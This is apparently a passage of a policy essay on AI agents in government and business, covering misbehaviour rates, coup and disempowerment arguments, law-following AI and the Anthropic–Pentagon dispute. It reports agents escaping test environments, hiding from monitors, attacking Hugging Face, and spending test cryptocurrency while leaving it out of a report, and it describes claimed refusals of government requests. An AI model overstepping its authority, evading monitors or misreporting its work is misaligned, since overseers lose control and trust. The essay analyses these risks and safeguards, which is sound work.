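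The data on how common such lapses are comes mostly from AI developers' own offices. OpenAI used a model to monitor tens of millions of its internal coding sessions, and each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour, such as getting round restrictions, affected less than 1% of traffic, according to AINews. That is a loose upper limit, since 1% of 10 million sessions is 100,000. At Anthropic, software blocked roughly 21,000 actions in August, or one in 47,000. Some of those may have been harmless mistakes, and the count leaves out anything the software missed. No company seems to have published comparable figures for agents that pay suppliers or decide claims.

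The best-known count has the same limitation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

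Normal safeguards seem to help a lot. OpenAI repeated the July test with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses, and found that they could make the models more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. If one run in ten went wrong without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 1,000. At that rate, an agency with 100,000 cases a month would still have 100 lapses a month. An agent should be far less likely to exceed its authority when handling ordinary claims than in a hacking test, but an agency would have to measure its own rate to know.

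### What the developers did

OpenAI paused some training twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI announced this pause on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October. It says the pause lasted 11 days and California says five, apparently because OpenAI counts from the incident and California from the announcement.

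During the second pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of its test environments, and the agents found new ways to reach the internet. The company fixed these and said it had found no remaining route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This leaves open whether agents could get out undetected with more effort. METR and Redwood separately found a weakness that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

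In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Giving up a release costs money, so the decision is better evidence than OpenAI's promises that it took the problem seriously. It also suggests that the problem remained two months after the breach.

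OpenAI now trains models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorised instructions. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that OpenAI has also agreed to let outside researchers examine its internal systems, although it can withhold some material. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

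California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about safety. AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged incidents. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) notes that these three companies traced their incidents to misconfigured tests, whereas OpenAI's agents worked round their restrictions.

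### What the same lapse would cost elsewhere

In a payments office, the cost would depend mostly on how long the lapse went unnoticed. Suppose agents pay 2,000 invoices an hour, averaging €2,000 each, and a fraudster gets false bank details into 1% of them. The office would lose €40,000 an hour. OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents with the break-in. If the office took nine eight-hour working days to notice the fraud, it would lose €2.88 million.

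Banks can sometimes recall a payment, but a fraudster is likely to move the money quickly. If the bank held payments to new accounts until evening, staff could cancel a bad batch the same day. A cap of €100,000 a day on such payments would limit the loss to €900,000 even if nobody noticed for nine days. The office should also check payments against the bank statement instead of the agent's report. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report.

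A tax authority could reverse some lapses. If a taxpayer hid a sentence in her return that made agents accept every expense, and a thousand others copied it, the authority could reassess all those returns once it discovered the trick. It could also refund people it had overcharged, though some might have borrowed money to pay.

If a tax authority's agents posted people's returns online, it could not reverse the disclosure. When OpenAI's agents posted 53 of ChatGPT users' uploaded images on outside websites, the company asked the sites to remove them, but some stayed online for a while. It couldn't warn the owners because it had already removed the information that linked the images to their accounts. A tax authority would know whose returns had been posted and could warn them, but people can't change their past income and medical expenses the way they can change a password.

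On a military network, even a reversible action can have permanent effects. If an agent turned off security alerts to finish a repair, staff could turn them back on in a minute, but they couldn't make plans secret again if an enemy had copied them in the meantime. An enemy might also be able to affect every copy of the agent by planting a single instruction.

An agent that left its own network to attack another country's could do the most harm. Hugging Face was under attack for days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, and a government attacked this way might retaliate sooner than that.

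## Who gains power when agents replace staff?

When agents replace staff, power tends to move to the leaders who direct the agents and to the companies that supply them. Leaders now depend on clerks, officers and engineers, who can refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist about it. An organisation run by agents would need far fewer of these people. How much their loss matters depends on how well staff restrain leaders now, and on whether laws, courts or the agents themselves could restrain them instead.

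### Leaders need other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply this argument to the seizure of a whole country. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Seizing power illegally, or keeping it, takes the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and workers.
2. Some of them may refuse or disclose the plan, and leaders who expect this are less likely to try.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do these people's work.
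4. A small group could control that AI and make it obey.
5. A small group could therefore seize power with much less support than it would need today.

The fourth step could happen if a head of government ordered systems that were openly loyal to him, if someone at an AI company trained a secret loyalty into a model that the army later bought, or if a few people kept the most capable models for themselves. Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as military strategy and cyberattack. The military systems now in use fall well short of the third step, since people still give the orders and fly most of the aircraft.

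The second step has some historical support. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Senior army officers refused to fire on them, which left the elected government undefended, and it fled. But many civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down much of the country. Kapp gave up after four days, and the elected government returned to power.

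If agents had run the ministries and the bank, Kapp would have needed the cooperation of only the few people who controlled the agents. An agent with strict limits on what it was authorised to do might also have refused to pay him, because he had no legal right to the money, but anyone with administrator access could have changed those limits.

The number of people matters most for secrecy. Suppose an illegal plan needs 200 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of disclosing it. The chance that nobody does is under 2% (0.98²⁰⁰). If agents that never disclose anything replace all but five of them, the chance rises to about 90%. The same applies to a company that hides its losses. Accountants at WorldCom, an American telephone company, made false entries on their managers' orders, but the company's internal auditors found the fraud and reported it in 2002.

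### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, but also by being needed. A firm has to pay workers enough to keep them, and what those workers buy with their wages influences what other firms produce.

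States have similar reasons to look after their citizens. They need taxpayers, and an army drawn from the population may refuse to shoot at it. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies after autocratic governments that needed educated workers invested in schools. "Rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, can give their citizens less attention.

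If €80 of every €100 that a government collects comes from people's wages and spending, a policy that drives a tenth of the workers abroad costs it about €8. If agents do most of the work and only €20 comes from people, the same policy costs €2. The government may then pay less attention to whether people leave, even if it is no crueller than before.

Kulveit and colleagues think the damage could spread between the economy, the state and public opinion, rather than the state correcting the economy or public opinion correcting the state. Suppose a delivery company replaces most of its staff with agents. It spends some of the savings on lobbying against a tax on agents, and some on persuasive media that makes the change seem inevitable. The government comes to rely on the company's taxes and has less reason to pay to train workers. Fewer people can then compete with the agents, so other companies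 replace their staff too.

Trying to fix one part could also weaken another. If the government taxed the company and gave everyone an income, people would have money but would depend on the state for it, and the state would depend less on them. If the state regulated AI-made media more strictly, it would gain more influence over what voters believe.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Managers adopt agents because their competitors do, and ministers adopt them because other countries do. Leaders may also prefer agents they can control because, unlike staff, such agents don't form independent power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

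### Testing the two arguments

Both arguments may overrate how well staff restrain their leaders. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men they could opt out of a massacre of Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. According to the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about a dozen of nearly 500 opted out at first, and the others carried it out. Leaders can often easily replace one person who refuses an order, though one person who discloses a secret may be enough to stop a plan. Staff also ran Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scheme for years, although some objected.

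Elections, courts and property rights would remain as well. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet democratic governments treat them generously, largely because they vote. This is good evidence that people can have political influence without being economically useful, but weaker evidence that they would keep it in a country where almost nobody is useful. Pensioners have working relatives who also vote, and the state still needs those relatives to collect taxes and keep order.

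The comparison with oil states is also disputed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) compared countries with their own pasts and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Agents might therefore do more harm where courts and elections are already weak.

If agents do the work, the profits still go to shareholders, who can replace the board. That could leave a small number of rich people with more power and everyone else with less. Kulveit and colleagues fear a further step, in which even the owners can't follow their agents' decisions. A country could reduce the concentration of power by taxing company ownership or spreading it more widely, but the owners might still be unable to follow what their agents decide.

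Rival agencies could still block a coup. If the courts, the police and the army each control their own agents, an order to the army's agents does not bind the others. Davidson and colleagues want several bodies to have access to advanced AI partly for this reason. They also want audits for secret loyalties and rules against using AI for coups. But if all the agencies rent the same model, one hidden loyalty could affect all of them.

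*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is questionable because people who see their influence shrinking may strike or vote for restrictions. But in one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while before they collapse, so people might feel little need to resist until they had lost much of their leverage.

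This also makes the argument hard to test. Labour still receives around 60% of American national output, and agents do a small part of the work in most companies, so the predicted loss of influence has barely had a chance to begin. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking signs such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money AI spends without supervision. These figures would be more informative than wages or growth, which could look healthy even as people lost influence.

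### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Another reply is that agents could refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that agents should do so even when instructed otherwise, and that governments should verify that agents are law-following before giving them any public power. The law would impose duties on agents, such as not forging documents, without making them legal persons.

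This could help a great deal in clear cases. If a leader ordered a million agents to falsify an election, all of them would refuse, whereas some people in a human workforce would be frightened or ambitious enough to help. But wording that got around one agent's training might work on nearly all of them.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) treats whether the law can give agents duties as a separate question from whether developers can make agents comply. The second problem looks harder, because agents in the 2026 incidents broke out of tests and hid what they had done. An agency would therefore need evidence that its agents obey the law even when nobody seems to be checking.

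Someone would also have to decide what the law means. If the agent relies on its own reading, the company that trained it has considerable influence over what the government can do. If it accepts the opinion of the government's lawyers, a leader can appoint lawyers who approve his plans. In 2002, for example, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that harsh interrogation methods, including waterboarding, were legal. Courts are more independent, but they usually rule months after an order, and an agent may have only seconds to decide whether to obey it.

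A workable design might have the agent refuse plainly illegal orders, carry out plainly legal ones, and send doubtful ones to an official outside the chain of command. Soldiers have a similar duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. The design would need enough officials to answer quickly, and the agent would have to recognise doubtful cases.

Even perfect obedience to the law is a limited safeguard. A law-following agent would have applied the Dutch all-or-nothing childcare rule for as long as the courts upheld it. A ruler who controls parliament can also change the law before giving an order. Some staff would still refuse the order or go to the press, but a law-following agent would not.

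### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If an agent's refusals depend on how a company trains its model, the company takes over some of the power that staff used to have. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over this power.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first developer of leading models to put them on classified government networks. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025, and in September it asked for the model to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

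In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept them. The company refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. On the 27th President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.

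On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use them in their work for the department. The government normally reserves the supply chain risk label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The article also cites a CNBC report that the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

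The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one. She held that the law behind it, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", did not cover a company openly enforcing its contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

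The second designation rests on a 2018 procurement law that covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). An agent designed to follow the law would have had trouble applying this statute, since three experienced judges disagreed about what it covers.

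On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). At the start of December no decision had been reported, and the exclusion remained in force.

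The exclusion covers only part of the government. Anthropic now offers a cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to approved public-sector teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

### Should a company or a government set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that nobody elected private firms to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a use of AI, but the public can't vote out a company's board.

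Commanders also need to know what a system will do before they depend on it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that sides with the Pentagon, says the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. An officer who meets such a refusal during an operation can't wait for a company to explain its policy. If five suppliers each had their own exclusions, planners would have to check every operation against all five sets.

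Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, extended the argument to contractors. He told CNBC that the department's supply chain includes weapons makers, so a model they can't use to develop weapons is a supply-chain risk. He also complained that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications", a restriction that goes beyond the two exclusions described in the court record.

Anthropic can reply that it wasn't trying to govern anyone. It offered a product with two stated limits, and the Pentagon was free to buy another. The company argues that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own, and a manufacturer often knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does.

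"Lawful" can also be a weak limit when the law is older than the technology. American agencies can buy some kinds of personal data without a warrant. No agency had enough staff to study such records for everyone in the country, which protected people's privacy where the law did not. AI agents could remove that protection without any change in the law.

In its petition contesting the penalty, Anthropic says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Even a much smaller loss could discourage other suppliers from refusing the Pentagon's demands.

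The Pentagon has a stronger case for ending its own contract than for restricting what contractors use, although an unexpected refusal could do as much harm in a contractor's targeting software as in the Pentagon's own systems. Anthropic's case for these two limits is stronger than its case for private control in general, because a company can abandon its limits when its owners or finances change, and another company might choose limits that protect only its own interests.

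Congress could settle both questions by passing a law that bans these uses or allows them, with or without conditions. Such a law would apply to every supplier and would outlast any one contract. Until then, the answers depend on what each company will accept and how badly the government wants that company's model.

### When a model changes or disappears

Governments and companies that can't build their own leading models have to rent them, often from the same few providers. Suppose the benefits agency from the previous example, whose agents handle 600 cases an hour, loses its model overnight. Its three reviewers each need six minutes to decide a case by hand, so together they can decide 30 an hour, and the other 570 people have to wait.

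Even 180 days may be too short to replace a model safely. The agency would have to rewrite its instructions, connect the new model to its records and test it on old cases. It might also need fresh legal authority for the new model's decisions. A supplier that knows this can raise its prices a lot before the agency finds it worthwhile to switch.

It can be harder to notice that a model has changed than that it is missing. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The later version may have changed how it answered rather than become less capable, but an office that relied on its answers would have had the same problem.

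A government that owns the computers still depends on the company that supplies the software. On 27 November Poland signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million for Palantir's Maven targeting software. Its defence minister said Polish forces would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* asks who will update the software, and what Poland will do if it doesn't renew the contract. Poland would also have to consider what happens if the American government, which has power over Palantir, disagrees with how Poland uses Maven.

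An organisation can reduce the risk by routinely sending some of its cases to a second supplier's model, so that it has a tested replacement. It could also run a model whose files it holds itself. No supplier could switch that model off, but the organisation would have to maintain it, and it might be less capable. Both options cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

The agency could also keep more caseworkers than it needs on an ordinary day. They couldn't clear 600 cases an hour, but they could issue payments to the people who would otherwise lose their homes. They would also know the work well enough to recognise an unlawful order, and the agency would need their cooperation to carry it out.
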